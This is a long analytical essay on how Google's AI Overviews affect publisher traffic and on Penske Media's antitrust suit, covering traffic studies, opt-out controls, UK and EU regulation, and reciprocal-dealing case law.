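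The Wikipedia loss looks surprisingly large for 2024. If it had all come from American readers, their visits would have fallen by 12% to 14%. Yet Semrush found AI Overviews on only 6.49% of searches in January 2025, according to Digiday. The difference is probably partly because Google had extended the summaries to many other countries by then, and because they were more common on the factual searches that lead to Wikipedia. English speakers may also have switched to chatbots faster than German or French speakers, which would have lowered English-language traffic even without AI Overviews.

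The method assumes that, without AI Overviews, traffic in the different languages would have moved in parallel. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested this by pretending that the launch had happened in March 2024, and found no significant effect. But they also calculated that the result would become doubtful if the languages had drifted apart for other reasons by 40% of the largest change before the launch for German, or 35% for French, which isn't a wide margin. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gave a loss of 16.53%, so the choice of language also matters. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of referrals as the measure. The Wikipedia study is good evidence that AI Overviews reduced visits in actual use, but the randomised experiment is a better guide to the size of the reduction.

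### Google's claim that clicks are stable

Google's main public answer is still its claim that total clicks to websites are "relatively stable". Reid (2025) made this claim in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, comparing clicks on ordinary search results with those of a year earlier. She gave no breakdown by type of site. She said reports of dramatic declines often relied on flawed methods, isolated examples or traffic changes from before the AI features launched.

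Even so, her claim could be true if people make enough extra searches to offset the clicks that AI Overviews remove. Suppose that summaries appear on 20% of searches and remove 38% of the clicks there. Clicks per search would then fall by 7.6%, and about 8% more searches would restore the total. The increase needed grows as summaries spread, reaching nearly 20% if they appear on 42% of searches.

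Google says that the summaries make people search more. On an earnings call for the second quarter of 2025, it reported an increase of over 10% for the kinds of search that show them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google* (2025). The experiment's results are too imprecise to confirm or rule this out. People who saw summaries made about five more searches in two weeks than people who didn't, from a base of roughly 95, but the margin of error was about 17 in either direction. Any extra searching did not make up for the lost clicks. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it made about 16 outside clicks each over the two weeks, including clicks from any additional searches, while people who didn't see it made between 23 and 24.

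Reid conceded that some sites were losing traffic because people were increasingly choosing forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand accounts.

Reid also claimed that Google was sending "slightly more quality clicks" than a year before, meaning visits where the user doesn't quickly go back. In theory, a summary satisfies people who would only have glanced at the page, so the readers who still click are more interested. PPC Land reported that the revised experiment tested this by measuring whether people pressed the back button, whether they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. None of these measures differed meaningfully between the two groups. The lost visitors seem to have been about as interested as the rest, which suggests that publishers cannot expect higher-quality visits to make up for the lost traffic.

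By contrast, Penske Media quotes a 2023 presentation in which Marc Najork of Google DeepMind said the loss of referrals was "hurting their ability to monetize", meaning publishers' ability to earn money from their content. This is evidence that a senior Google scientist expected the harm before launch. It does not show that Reid was wrong about total clicks, because Najork was describing searches that Google answers directly. Reid agreed that people looking for a quick fact, such as the date of the next full moon, may not click any further.

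Google has since begun to show site owners their clicks from its AI features in Search Console, as Wilson-Beales (2026) reported on 1 December 2026 in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*. Google says that half of the sites appearing in these features every day get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Most of the sites Wilson-Beales checked did not, although they weren't a representative sample. All of these sites appeared in AI features more often than before, but click-through rates had fallen on most of them.

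The new reports don't show how much traffic publishers have lost, because they count the clicks that AI features send but not the clicks that people would have made without those features. A Rolling Stone article could get 50 clicks from a link in an AI Overview and still be worse off if it would have got 80 from the ordinary results. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a website that tried to get around this problem by opting out of Google's AI features. The site estimated that they had supplied 21% of its clicks, and that its ordinary listings may have gained some clicks after it opted out. In the randomised experiment, links inside Google's answers supplied only about 8% of clicks.

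### How much traffic Penske could have lost

These results can refine the rough estimate of Penske's losses, which multiplied coverage by the share of clicks lost where a summary appears. The first row of the table shows that estimate, and the other rows use different values. The last column assumes that Google supplies half of Penske's visits and that other traffic stays the same.

| Coverage | Clicks lost where a summary appears | Google visits lost | All visits lost |
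|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34.5% | 6.9% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 58% | 11.6% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 42% | 38% | 16% | 8% |

The first row best matches the time when Penske sued, and it is in line with the declines publishers were reporting in mid-2025. It may be somewhat too high, because 34.5% is the loss for the top result and Penske's links often rank lower. The last row uses the coverage and loss from the 2026 experiment. If Penske's coverage has since grown to that level, its losses from AI Overviews may have more than doubled.

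All four rows depend on the assumption that searches with and without a summary would otherwise bring in equally many clicks. In the experiment, with the summaries hidden, searches that would have shown one averaged 0.61 outside clicks, and other searches averaged 0.66. Using those rates instead of equal ones lowers the first estimate from 6.9% to about 6.5%, so the assumption is close enough for search in general.

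It could still be badly wrong for affiliate revenue, which depends on a particular group of searches. What matters there is the share of affiliate revenue that came from searches showing a summary. At a loss of 34.5% per search, that share would need to be about 97% for affiliate revenue to fall by a third. At 58% it would need to be about 57%, and even if nobody who saw a summary clicked, it would need to be a third. Shopping searches would have to show summaries far more often than Penske's searches as a whole, but Ahrefs found that 99.2% of the terms that trigger an AI Overview are informational. (Someone looking for the best wireless earbuds is arguably after information as well as a purchase, so the categories aren't watertight.)

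The timing also makes it harder to attribute the fall to AI Overviews, because it came before they appeared on 20% of the searches that show Penske's sites. If the share at the end of 2024 was close to the 6.49% that Semrush measured for searches in general in January 2025, AI Overviews could have removed only about 6.5% of Penske's visits from Google, even if nobody who saw one clicked through.

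Something else must have caused most of the loss. Lower rankings may be one cause, and a broader decline in clicks may be another. In the Ahrefs data, the top result's click-through rate fell by 45% between March 2024 and March 2025 even on informational searches without an AI Overview. Law links the long decline in clicks to older features that answer questions on Google's own page, such as featured snippets. If clicks to Penske's product reviews fell by a similar amount, and commissions fell in line with clicks, that alone would have cost the company more than a third of its affiliate revenue.

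## Why Penske said it could not keep its articles out of AI Overviews

Penske said it could keep its articles out of AI Overviews only by leaving Google Search altogether. This was nearly true when it sued in September 2025, but it left out a less drastic control that could keep a page's text out of the summaries. Google has since added a separate opt-out under pressure from a British regulator, and made it available to websites worldwide a month before Judge Mehta dismissed the suit.

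### The controls available in 2025

Penske could have used robots.txt to block Googlebot from some or all of its pages. But Google uses the same crawler to collect text for AI Overviews and ordinary search results, so blocking it would have put about half of Penske's visits at risk. Penske called the prospect "devastating". Its February 2026 brief also quoted the chief executive of People Inc., a large magazine publisher, who said that Google's single crawler "makes it unblockable for us".

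A publisher could instead add a tag called "nosnippet" to a page's code. Google treats the tag as an instruction not to show any of the page's text in search results or feed it to the model that writes AI Overviews. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* confirms that the controls it built for featured snippets also apply to AI Overviews. The page stays in the ordinary results, but its link appears with a headline and no description. That probably reduces clicks, since people use the description to decide whether to open a page, but almost certainly by far less than blocking Googlebot would. Google also offers versions of the tag that cap the length of the text it may use or exclude a marked passage. So Rolling Stone could, in principle, have given Google two sentences to show under a link and withheld the rest of the article.

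The nosnippet control makes Penske's claim that its "only option" was to leave Google Search too strong, at least for grounding. Penske did not discuss nosnippet when it made that claim. Elsewhere it said that blocking the crawler was the only way to opt out "completely", which is easier to defend because nosnippet does not stop Google from training models on a page. Penske would have had good support for saying that no control removed a page from AI Overviews while leaving its ordinary listing unchanged.

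Google announced a third control, Google-Extended, in September 2023. Publishers can add this instruction to robots.txt without hurting their place in search results. It controls whether Google can use their articles in its Gemini chatbot, then called Bard, and in Vertex AI, Google's service for selling AI models to other businesses. But it did not apply to Search, so if a publisher used it, its articles could still appear in AI Overviews. Penske also said that Google kept training its search models on articles from publishers that had opted out this way, and that Google had confirmed this in the government's antitrust case.

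Penske also said that Google-Extended kept articles only from "improving" Google's other models, not from training them in the first place. *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, instead treats Google-Extended as an opt-out from training outside Search, though it notes that publishers were unsure how the control worked in practice. The difference matters little to the lawsuit, because on either account Google-Extended did not keep articles out of AI Overviews.

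### Google's "hard red line"

In an internal document from April 2024, which became public in the government's case, Google considered giving publishers more choice over training and grounding in Search Generative Experience, the forerunner of AI Overviews. According to Penske Media, Google drew a "hard red line" at letting publishers keep their articles out of grounding because, it said, grounding was "evolving into a space for monetization". Google added no new control, and its staff recommended that Search make its update with "no public announcement".

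Google already knew that publishers' consent was in dispute. A month earlier, the French competition authority had fined Google €250 million after finding that the company had used press publishers' articles to train and ground its chatbot without telling them.

Penske quotes only a few words of the document, and by "monetization" Google may have meant advertisements beside AI answers, sales of grounding to business customers through Vertex AI, or publishers starting to charge for their articles. All three reasons are commercial rather than technical, so the document is good evidence that Google thought it could separate grounding from ordinary search and chose not to. It is weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because companies are generally allowed to refuse a concession that would cost them money.

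### Why a separate opt-out might not be enough

Penske argued that even with a separate opt-out, it would not be free to withhold its articles while Google kept AI Overviews at the top of the page. A publisher that opts out leaves the most visible links, those in and around the summary, to its rivals, and its own link appears below a summary of their work. In AI Mode, which has no ordinary results, its link does not appear at all. Penske predicted a "race to the bottom" in which virtually all publishers opt in and only Google benefits.

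A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose that Variety and a rival trade paper are the only sources for a piece of casting news, and that:

- With no AI Overview, searches for the news bring each of them 100 visits.
- If either one opts in, Google can write a summary. It removes 38% of the clicks, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which leaves 124 visits for the two to share.
- If only one opts in, it has the only link in the summary and gets 105 of the 124.

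| | Rival stays out | Rival opts in |
|---|---|---|
| **Variety stays out** | Variety 100, rival 100 | Variety 19, rival 105 |
| **Variety opts in** | Variety 105, rival 19 | Variety 62, rival 62 |

Variety gets more visits by opting in, whatever its rival does. It gets 105 visits instead of 100 if the rival stays out, and 62 instead of 19 if the rival opts in. The rival faces the same choice, so both opt in and get 62 visits each, instead of the 100 each they would get if both stayed out. They could agree to stay out together, but a joint boycott by competitors might itself break antitrust law.

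The third assumption is doubtful. For Variety to gain by opting in alone, it must get more than 100 of the 124 remaining visits, or over 80%. In the experiment, links inside Google's answers supplied only about 8% of clicks. At that rate, about 10 of the 124 visits would come through the summary. If the two papers split the other 114 evenly, the one that opted in would get 67 and the other 57. As long as its rival stayed out, Variety would do better to stay out too, because it would get 100 visits instead of 67. Even if summary links supplied 21% of visits, the share that one website estimated after opting out in 2026, the paper that opted in alone would get only 75.

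But the assumption that Google has only two sources is also unrealistic, and the race to the bottom that Penske describes is more plausible with hundreds of publishers. Dozens of sites repeat casting news within hours, so Google can usually write the summary whether or not Variety opts in. Once the rival has opted in, Variety gets 57 visits by staying out of the summary and 62 by joining it. It will opt in, and so will every other publisher in its position, although they would all get more visits if they all stayed out.

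Based on the same numbers, the penalty for staying out seems fairly modest. Variety would lose about 8% of these visits, or about 21% using the other website's estimate. It would lose nearly all of them if it blocked Googlebot. The bigger problem is that a publisher that opts out alone doesn't get its lost readers back, because the summary still appears. Opting out should work better for exclusive material. Google would have no other source for Kory Grow's interviews with Ozzy Osbourne, for example, until other sites quoted them. The penalty will grow if people move from ordinary search to AI Mode, where a publisher that stays out gets no visits.

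### Google's reply

Google argued that nobody was forcing Penske to let it index its content. According to Penske Media, Google wrote in its motion to dismiss that if Penske felt pressured to do so, "that is a function of competitive pressure". On this view, publishers are free to decide what Googlebot may collect, and they let it in because search visitors are valuable and could otherwise go to rivals.

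This argument has some merit, because in the example above Google threatens nobody, and the publishers' rivalry is enough to make them all opt in. But Google chose to collect pages for search and AI with one crawler, and it decides what goes at the top of the page. Penske replied that in a competitive market it could have blocked any search engine that asked for too much and relied on the others. With Google handling about 89% of searches, it had no such alternative. Penske seems right, because a company that gets almost all its search visitors from Google gains little from being free to block Googlebot. Whether that pressure amounted to an unlawful agreement is a separate legal question.

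### The opt-out Britain required

The CMA gave publishers much of what Penske said they lacked. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows it to set rules for how Google treats the businesses that depend on it. It proposed rules on publishers' content in January 2026 and imposed them on 3 June. According to the CMA, Google must:

- let publishers keep their articles out of AI features in Search, for both grounding and training, and out of its other AI services;
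- not rank or display a site differently in the ordinary results because it has opted out;
- tell publishers how often people see and click their links in AI features;
- take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately.

Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until March 2027 to let publishers opt out page by page. It had objected that this would require constantly recrawling pages and confuse users, but later accepted that it could build the option in nine months.

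The rules protect publishers anywhere in the world, but only for answers that Google shows to people in the UK. They cover Penske for its British readers but not for its much larger American audience. The CMA also added a clause to stop Google from retaliating in other countries, for instance by ranking a site lower there because it had opted out in the UK.

Many publishers wanted Google to go further and run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler in robots.txt and still admit the search one. One trade association pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI already run separate crawlers. The CMA thought this would work about as well as better controls but would cost more, partly because a small extra burden on each site adds up across Google's whole index. It also declined to require separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode, because it thought too many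 options would make the choice harder.

Google announced its own opt-out on the day the CMA published its decision. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes a switch in Search Console that removes a site from AI Overviews and AI Mode and stops Google from grounding answers in its pages. A site that opts out gets no traffic from those features, but Google says it will not use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search. Google tested the switch in Britain first and, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026), had extended it to all websites worldwide by 31 August 2026. About two years earlier, Google's staff had treated offering this choice as a "hard red line". Penske's amended complaint dates from 2025, before the switch was announced.

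### The European investigation

The European Commission has moved more slowly. It opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers or gives itself privileged access to their content, at the expense of rival AI developers, according to its *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*. DW reported that the inquiry covers payment and the conditions for keeping content out of AI summaries, which are Penske's two main grievances. The European Publishers Council (2026) filed a formal complaint in February that Google was abusing its dominance in search through AI Overviews and AI Mode.

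By September, the Commission was asking publishers about Google's new opt-out (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026). It asked partly about their position in conventional search results, and their answers could influence the investigation, PYMNTS reported. The investigation was still open at the end of October, when five French publisher groups added evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July (Rijo, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, 2026). Google could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

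### How far the new opt-out meets Penske's complaint

Penske can now remove its articles from AI Overviews and keep them in ordinary search results, which it said in 2025 was impossible. Because each of its titles has its own website, it could remove Deadline, for example, and leave Variety in. Comparing the two sites' traffic would give Penske some of the evidence of its own losses that was missing from its complaint. The opt-out also makes part of the injunction Penske wanted less necessary, but it doesn't make up for the readers lost since May 2024.

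Google's controls only partly cover training. Its description of the switch mentions appearing in AI features and grounding, but not training. Google told the CMA that it could also exclude articles withheld through Google-Extended when fine-tuning models that it uses only for AI features in Search. It does not have to remove articles that its models have already learned from, and it may still use open-source datasets that contain withheld articles. This gap is fairly small for Penske because its current stories reach the summaries through grounding.

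Penske's argument about the top of the page is harder to answer. Several publishers and academics also told the CMA that AI Overviews were so prominent that publishers might be afraid to withdraw from them. The CMA acknowledged the concern but did not test it. It said it would monitor how publishers fared and, if necessary, bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value".

Google also began showing Top Stories, its selection of news links, inside AI Overviews while the opt-out was still rolling out, according to Southern's (2026) *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*. If publishers that opt out lose those links as well, the penalty for a news site could be well above the 8% in the example. The Next Web's *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* makes the broader point that Google controls both the options it offers publishers and how those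 options affect their visibility.

The opt-out also does not oblige Google to pay publishers. Penske argued that, without its monopoly, Google would have to buy the right to use articles, as other AI companies do. The CMA says the new controls will help publishers negotiate content deals. They will help to the extent that losing the articles would hurt Google, which is more likely if many publishers opt out than if Penske does so alone. Theo Bamber, who runs the News Media Association, a British trade body, called the rules a "significant step" but said that fair payment would still need political support, according to The Next Web's *UK forces Google to let publishers opt out of AI search results*.

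Some publishers may have already given up the choice to opt out. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reported in July that new deals with Google prevent publishers from opting out of AI indexing, though this presumably applies only to publishers that signed them.

Other publishers were waiting for better data. PPC Land noted in June that Google's first reports on its AI features showed how often a site appeared in them but not how many clicks it got. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that in November the Daily Mail and Trusted Reviews, a product-review site, were among the publishers delaying a test of the opt-out until Google supplied click data, due on 3 December. Even with that data, some of them will have to opt out to learn what they would gain from it.

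## The claim that Google forced publishers to trade content for traffic

Penske's main legal claim was that Google would send it search visitors only if it let Google use its articles for AI without payment. Antitrust lawyers call this reciprocal dealing, and US courts have sometimes held it illegal when the company making the demand has enough market power. Judge Mehta rejected the claim because he found no agreement between Google and Penske, so he didn't need to decide how much pressure Google had put on publishers. His ruling fits the precedents fairly well, but it doesn't resolve Penske's argument that publishers have no alternative to Google.

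### How reciprocal dealing works

Farmers who grow sugar beets usually have to sell them to a nearby factory, because beets are heavy and spoil. In the 1970s U and I, a sugar company in the northwestern United States, refused to buy beets unless the farmer had grown them from its seed. A rival seed company sued, and in *Betaseed v. U & I* (1982) a federal appeals court revived the suit, treating this kind of coercion as similar to tying. Farmers facing such a demand choose seed to keep their buyer, so a company with better or cheaper seed can still lose sales.

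Penske's theory has the same structure with the roles reversed. U and I used its power as a buyer of beets to sell seed, while Google, Penske said, used its power as a supplier of search visitors to obtain articles. Penske accepted the original exchange of access for visitors, which it called the "fundamental bargain" of the commercial web, and said it admitted Googlebot "for the limited purpose of generating search referral traffic". It objected to the AI uses that Google later added as a condition.

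Tying is slightly different because the customer has to buy two things from the same seller, and publishers don't buy articles from Google. Mehta had made this point in March 2026 against the Helena newspaper publishers, who had pleaded tying. According to PPC Land, he wrote that Google was, if anything, the one "buying" the news content, and that courts regard such demands as "hard bargaining". Reciprocal dealing fit Penske's facts better because it involves a customer who buys one thing and has to sell another.

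Google objected that a market for search referral traffic "makes no sense" because it doesn't sell traffic to publishers, and users decide whether to click. Penske Media replied that a market can exist without money changing hands. Mehta himself had found one for general search, which is free to users, and a California court had accepted a market for "physician referrals". This reply answers the objection about price but doesn't quite answer the one about clicks, because Google offers its search engine to users, whereas a visit to rollingstone.com depends on whether a user clicks.

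### Republishing, training and grounding as separate markets

Penske said that Google demanded articles for three uses, each with its own market. Google could, for example, republish a passage from Rolling Stone's "Ozzy and Me" as a featured snippet, train a future model on the whole text, or ground an AI Overview in the article on the day it appeared.

Courts put two products in the same market when buyers can substitute one for the other. A licence to train a model on Rolling Stone's archive is of little use to a company that wants today's entertainment news in its answers, and permission for one use doesn't cover other uses. As evidence that AI companies already buy such rights, Penske Media cited OpenAI's partnership with the Washington Post, a licensing programme at the AI search company Perplexity, and reports that OpenAI's content deals were worth "tens of millions" of dollars.

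In these markets, companies without a search monopoly pay for articles. Google doesn't, so Penske inferred that Google's control of search traffic explains the difference. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. OpenAI sends publishers far fewer visitors than Google does, so it has less to offer them besides money, and some of what it pays may be for protection against copyright suits.

Google replied that the markets were not distinct because a publisher can license the same article for several uses. Penske answered that being able to sell an article twice doesn't make the two uses interchangeable, and that its claim would work equally well with a single market for AI content. Penske seems right on both points. Republishing and grounding are hard to separate, though, because Google grounds an AI Overview in an article and then publishes a paraphrase of that article.

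### What Penske had to show

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main US antitrust statute. Section 1 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 bans monopolisation, which a company can commit on its own. Penske made a reciprocal dealing claim under each section. In substance, it had to allege:

- an agreement to exchange one thing for another;
- Google's market power over search referral traffic;
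- coercion, meaning that Penske supplied its articles because of that power and not because the terms were attractive;
- harm to competition, not just to Penske.

Market power was the easiest of these to show because of the 2024 monopoly ruling, and it also supported the allegation of coercion. Half of Penske's visits come from Google, and Penske could lose all of them by blocking it. If four equal search engines supplied those visits instead, Penske could block one that demanded free articles for AI and lose about an eighth of its visits (50% ÷ 4), and probably less, because some readers would find the articles through the other three.

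Judge Mehta had already accepted much of this claim in his September 2025 remedies decision. He described publishers as "caught between a rock and a hard place" and said they had "little choice" but to let Google crawl their pages. Penske Media also cited internal Google documents that referred to a "forced choice".

Penske relied on *Key Enterprises v. Venice Hospital* (1990), a dispute over home medical equipment in Florida, for the legal definition of coercion. The appeals court said that coercion is unlawful when one side has enough market power to "unduly influence" the other into treating it better than a free market would, and the other side complies. This helped Penske because the definition seems to require only compliance from the weaker side. But the court later vacated the decision, so it isn't binding even in Florida.

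The amount of harm to competition Penske had to allege depended on which of two tests applied. Courts treat some conduct, such as price-fixing between rivals, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons (illegal "per se"). They judge most other conduct under the "rule of reason", weighing its harm to competition against its benefits.

Tying is sometimes automatically illegal, and Penske wanted coerced reciprocal dealing treated the same way. It cited *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984), in which a Louisiana hospital required surgical patients to use its chosen firm of anaesthetists. The Supreme Court kept the automatic rule for sellers with market power but ruled for the hospital because 70% of local patients went elsewhere. Under *Teradata v. SAP* (2024), an appeals court decision, the rule applies if the defendant has market power over the first product and the arrangement affects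 a "not insubstantial" amount of commerce in the second.

That threshold is low. In 1969 the Supreme Court thought about $200,000 was enough. Penske said it spends "hundreds of millions of dollars" creating content. That figure is the cost of making the articles, not the price of using them, but the licence fees that other AI companies pay would also clear the threshold.

Under the automatic rule, Google could not have defended itself by showing that AI Overviews help users. It argued that courts should not condemn a "novel" practice in a technology market without studying its effects. *United States v. Microsoft* (2001) was a strong precedent for Google. In that case the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court above Mehta, declined to apply the automatic rule when Microsoft tied its web browser to Windows. Penske replied that the Microsoft judges had a full trial record, and that Mehta could wait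 until after discovery to choose the test.

Penske said it also satisfied the rule of reason, because Google had pushed the price of articles below the competitive level and left publishers with less to spend on reporting. Harm to suppliers can count as harm to competition. In *United States v. Bertelsmann* (2022), which Penske cited, a judge blocked a merger of two book publishers because it would probably have reduced authors' advances.

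Google answered that it had not shut out other buyers or stopped Penske from licensing its articles elsewhere. This was a weakness in Penske's case, because Google's rivals can still buy Penske's articles, whereas rival seed companies in the beet dispute lost sales. Penske's best reply was that Google's rivals have to pay for what Google gets free, which gives Google an advantage unrelated to the quality of its AI.

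### Penske's evidence of a bargain

Penske relied on long practice and Google's public statements to show that publishers exchanged articles for visitors. It did not claim to have a signed contract. Its best evidence was Google's 2020 phrase "fundamental fair exchange", which Google used to describe an arrangement in which publishers let it crawl their sites and it linked back to them. PPC Land reported that the Helena publishers' complaint had similarly quoted a Google News manager, who spoke of a "balance" between what Google gains from indexing news and "the benefit we give to publishers in the form of traffic".

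Penske also pointed out that in February 2026 Microsoft, which runs a rival search engine, described the open web as resting on "an implicit value exchange".

These statements show that both sides benefited and knew it, but not that either had committed to anything. The owner of a restaurant next to a theatre might call the arrangement a fair exchange, since the theatre brings in diners and the restaurant feeds theatregoers, but neither would owe the other anything if the theatre opened its own café. Microsoft's use of the word "implicit" also helps Google about as much as it helps Penske.

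### Google's two defences

Google's main defence was that there was no deal. In November 2025 it argued that neither Penske nor Chegg had alleged even the agreement that a reciprocal dealing claim requires (Whitford, 2025, *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case*). In its January 2026 motion, Google added that it had never "promised to deliver" any visitors and "cannot force users to click on links". It called its behaviour "mere unilateral conduct" and cited two older cases in which courts had found no reciprocal deal where one company bought from another only to "maintain good relations" or "curry favor".

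Penske Media replied that the judges in those cases had full evidence, whereas Mehta had to accept Penske's account of a long-standing agreement as true. It said Google's obligation was to provide "search distribution that in fact induces user clicks", not to make anybody click. This obligation is vague, because Google changes its rankings all the time and Penske did not say how far Variety would have to fall, or how many visitors it would have to lose, before Google had broken the agreement.

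Google also argued that search traffic is a "free service", so it could not be using the traffic to coerce anyone. Penske had a good answer, which was that publishers provide articles in exchange for visitors.

Google's other defence was that it had only declined to deal on Penske's preferred terms, which companies are usually free to do. The leading case is *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), in which an AT&T customer complained that Verizon had given competing phone companies poor access to its network. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not require Verizon to give its rivals more help. In Google's view, Penske was asking for similar help because it wanted to appear in search results without contributing to AI Overviews.

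One of Penske's three answers was that *Trinko* protects a company that refuses to help a rival, whereas Penske is a supplier to Google's search engine. This is partly true, but Penske also complained throughout the case that Google competes with it for readers.

Penske's second, stronger answer was that Google had attached a condition to their dealings rather than refused to deal. Courts can find a condition illegal even where they would allow an outright refusal. Otherwise tying would hardly ever be illegal, since a seller can always describe it as a refusal to sell the first product alone. Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, had rejected nearly the same argument from Google in a 2025 case about its advertising technology.

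Penske's last answer relied on *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the main exception to the rule. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains, which had stopped selling a joint lift pass with the owner of the fourth. Penske said Google had similarly abandoned an established arrangement. The comparison is weak because Google still indexes Penske's pages and sends it visitors. The Aspen company also turned away business to hurt its rival, while Google seems to expect AI Overviews to make its search engine more attractive.

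On balance, Penske's second answer gave it the stronger argument. But a plaintiff that challenges the conditions of a deal must first show that the deal exists.

### "An expectation is not an agreement"

Mehta agreed with Google that the publishers had not made a plausible claim of reciprocal dealing (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed*). They had alleged no negotiated terms, no commitments and no communications in which the two sides accepted a bargain. According to Mehta, their expectation of visitors "is simply how a general search engine works" (quoted in Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*).

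Mehta also found that publishers had "voluntarily acceded" to a price of zero for Google's crawling, according to Tobitt's *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google* (2026). On this view, publishers let Googlebot crawl their sites because they want the visitors, even though Google has made them no promise.

The ruling followed from what Mehta had written six months earlier in the Helena case. He said that publishers make no commercial agreement to obtain search referrals, but put their websites on the open internet in the hope that people will click. PPC Land quoted him as saying they were "in no sense purchasers". He also thought that the Helena publishers had contradicted themselves by treating traffic both as something they bought and as payment for their news. That criticism seems too harsh, because in any barter each side's goods are the payment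 for the other's. The more serious problem was that the publishers and Google had not agreed to a trade.

The judge wrote in 2025 that publishers had "little choice" about crawling, but wrote in 2026 that they had voluntarily accepted its terms. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the second is about crawling for ordinary search, which publishers had welcomed for years. Penske itself said that it had let Google crawl its sites without payment because it received visitors in return. It's much harder to call publishers' acceptance of AI Overviews voluntary, because Google added them to an arrangement that publishers already depended on.

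The lack of an agreement clearly defeats a claim under Section 1. It is less obvious why it should defeat a claim under Section 2, since a monopolist can violate that section by acting alone. The likely reason is that Penske chose to plead reciprocal dealing, which is by definition a deal.

### Whether giving in counts as agreeing

Penske Media's best argument against this reasoning was that people often agree to things by what they do. A driver who passes a sign listing the prices and parks in a garage agrees to pay without signing or saying anything. Penske could say that Google made its terms clear enough and that publishers accepted them by continuing to admit Googlebot. Penske argued that Google had forced publishers across the industry to agree to its terms, and that this was the "combination" that Section 1 prohibits.

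The Supreme Court has sometimes accepted this kind of argument. In *Perma Life Mufflers v. International Parts* (1968), dealers in Midas mufflers challenged restrictions they had followed unwillingly. The Court said that a dealer could allege an illegal combination with Midas from the day he complied. Penske did not cite the case in its brief, although it is probably the most helpful precedent for treating submission as a form of agreement. However, the dealers had signed franchise contracts.

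Later law is less favourable to Penske. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Court said that a distributor's sale of weedkiller at the price Monsanto suggested was not enough to prove an agreement. There must also be evidence that the manufacturer sought the distributor's agreement and that the distributor communicated it. Monsanto lost because it had pressed distributors over their prices and one of them had told the company that it would comply. Mehta seems to have been looking for similar evidence from Penske when he noted the absence of communications showing assent. Leaving Googlebot unblocked signals only that a publisher allows Google to crawl its pages, not that it agrees to their use in AI Overviews.

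The garage example also doesn't fit Google's side of the exchange. A garage owner who takes a driver's money owes the driver a parking space, but Google tells website owners that it does not guarantee to index or show any page, even one that follows all its rules. Penske says Google had indexed 6.7 million of its web addresses, but Penske did not identify a promise about any of them. Publishers may have agreed to something by letting Googlebot in, but it is hard to find what Google agreed to in return, which is the best reason for thinking Mehta was right on the complaint before him.

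Penske's theory would also have been very broad. If admitting a crawler and receiving visitors were enough to form an agreement, Google would have one with almost every website in its index, including hobby blogs whose owners have never thought about the matter. This breadth counts less against the theory than it seems to, because a plaintiff has to show several other things after showing an agreement. Finding an agreement for antitrust purposes also wouldn't make it an enforceable contract, so Google would not owe each blogger a place in the results.

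Under the ruling, the result may depend on whether publishers formally accepted Google's terms. If Google had made every publisher click a button saying "I agree to supply my articles for AI Overviews in return for a place in Search", Penske could have pointed to an agreement, even though its bargaining position and losses would have been the same. A powerful company can therefore reduce its risk under this doctrine by imposing its terms through software without asking anyone to accept them.

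Penske might have used some of Google's written terms to support its claim. According to PPC Land, the Helena publishers said that anyone using Search Console, or Google's similar tool for news publishers, had to accept a royalty-free, "perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide" licence for the content they submitted. In its brief, Penske instead based its argument about agreement on crawling and traffic. The licence would not necessarily have been enough to support the claim, because pages that Googlebot collects by itself are not obviously content that a publisher has "submitted".

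### What legal scholars made of the claim

When Penske sued, some legal experts were optimistic that the suit could succeed where others had failed, because it relied on antitrust law, CJR reported in September 2025. Authors had lost important copyright rulings against the AI companies Anthropic and Meta that June.

The Helena ruling in March 2026 made the claim look weaker but not hopeless. Daryl Lim, a law professor at Penn State, called it a setback but not a decisive defeat for Penske, according to Penn State Dickinson Law's *Associate Dean Daryl Lim comments on Google AI antitrust litigation*. He said the ruling was based on defects in how the newspapers pleaded their case, including their standing to sue. The Capitol Forum's *Dismissal of News Publisher Suit Against Google’s AI Summaries Is Setback* (2026) also said in its headline that the ruling was no "death knell" for Penske.

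Mehta concluded that publishers make no commercial agreement for search traffic. Because this was a conclusion about how search works, Penske could not avoid it by describing the same crawling and visits more carefully. Lim was right that better drafting can cure many defects, and Penske's complaint did avoid some of the defects in Helena's.

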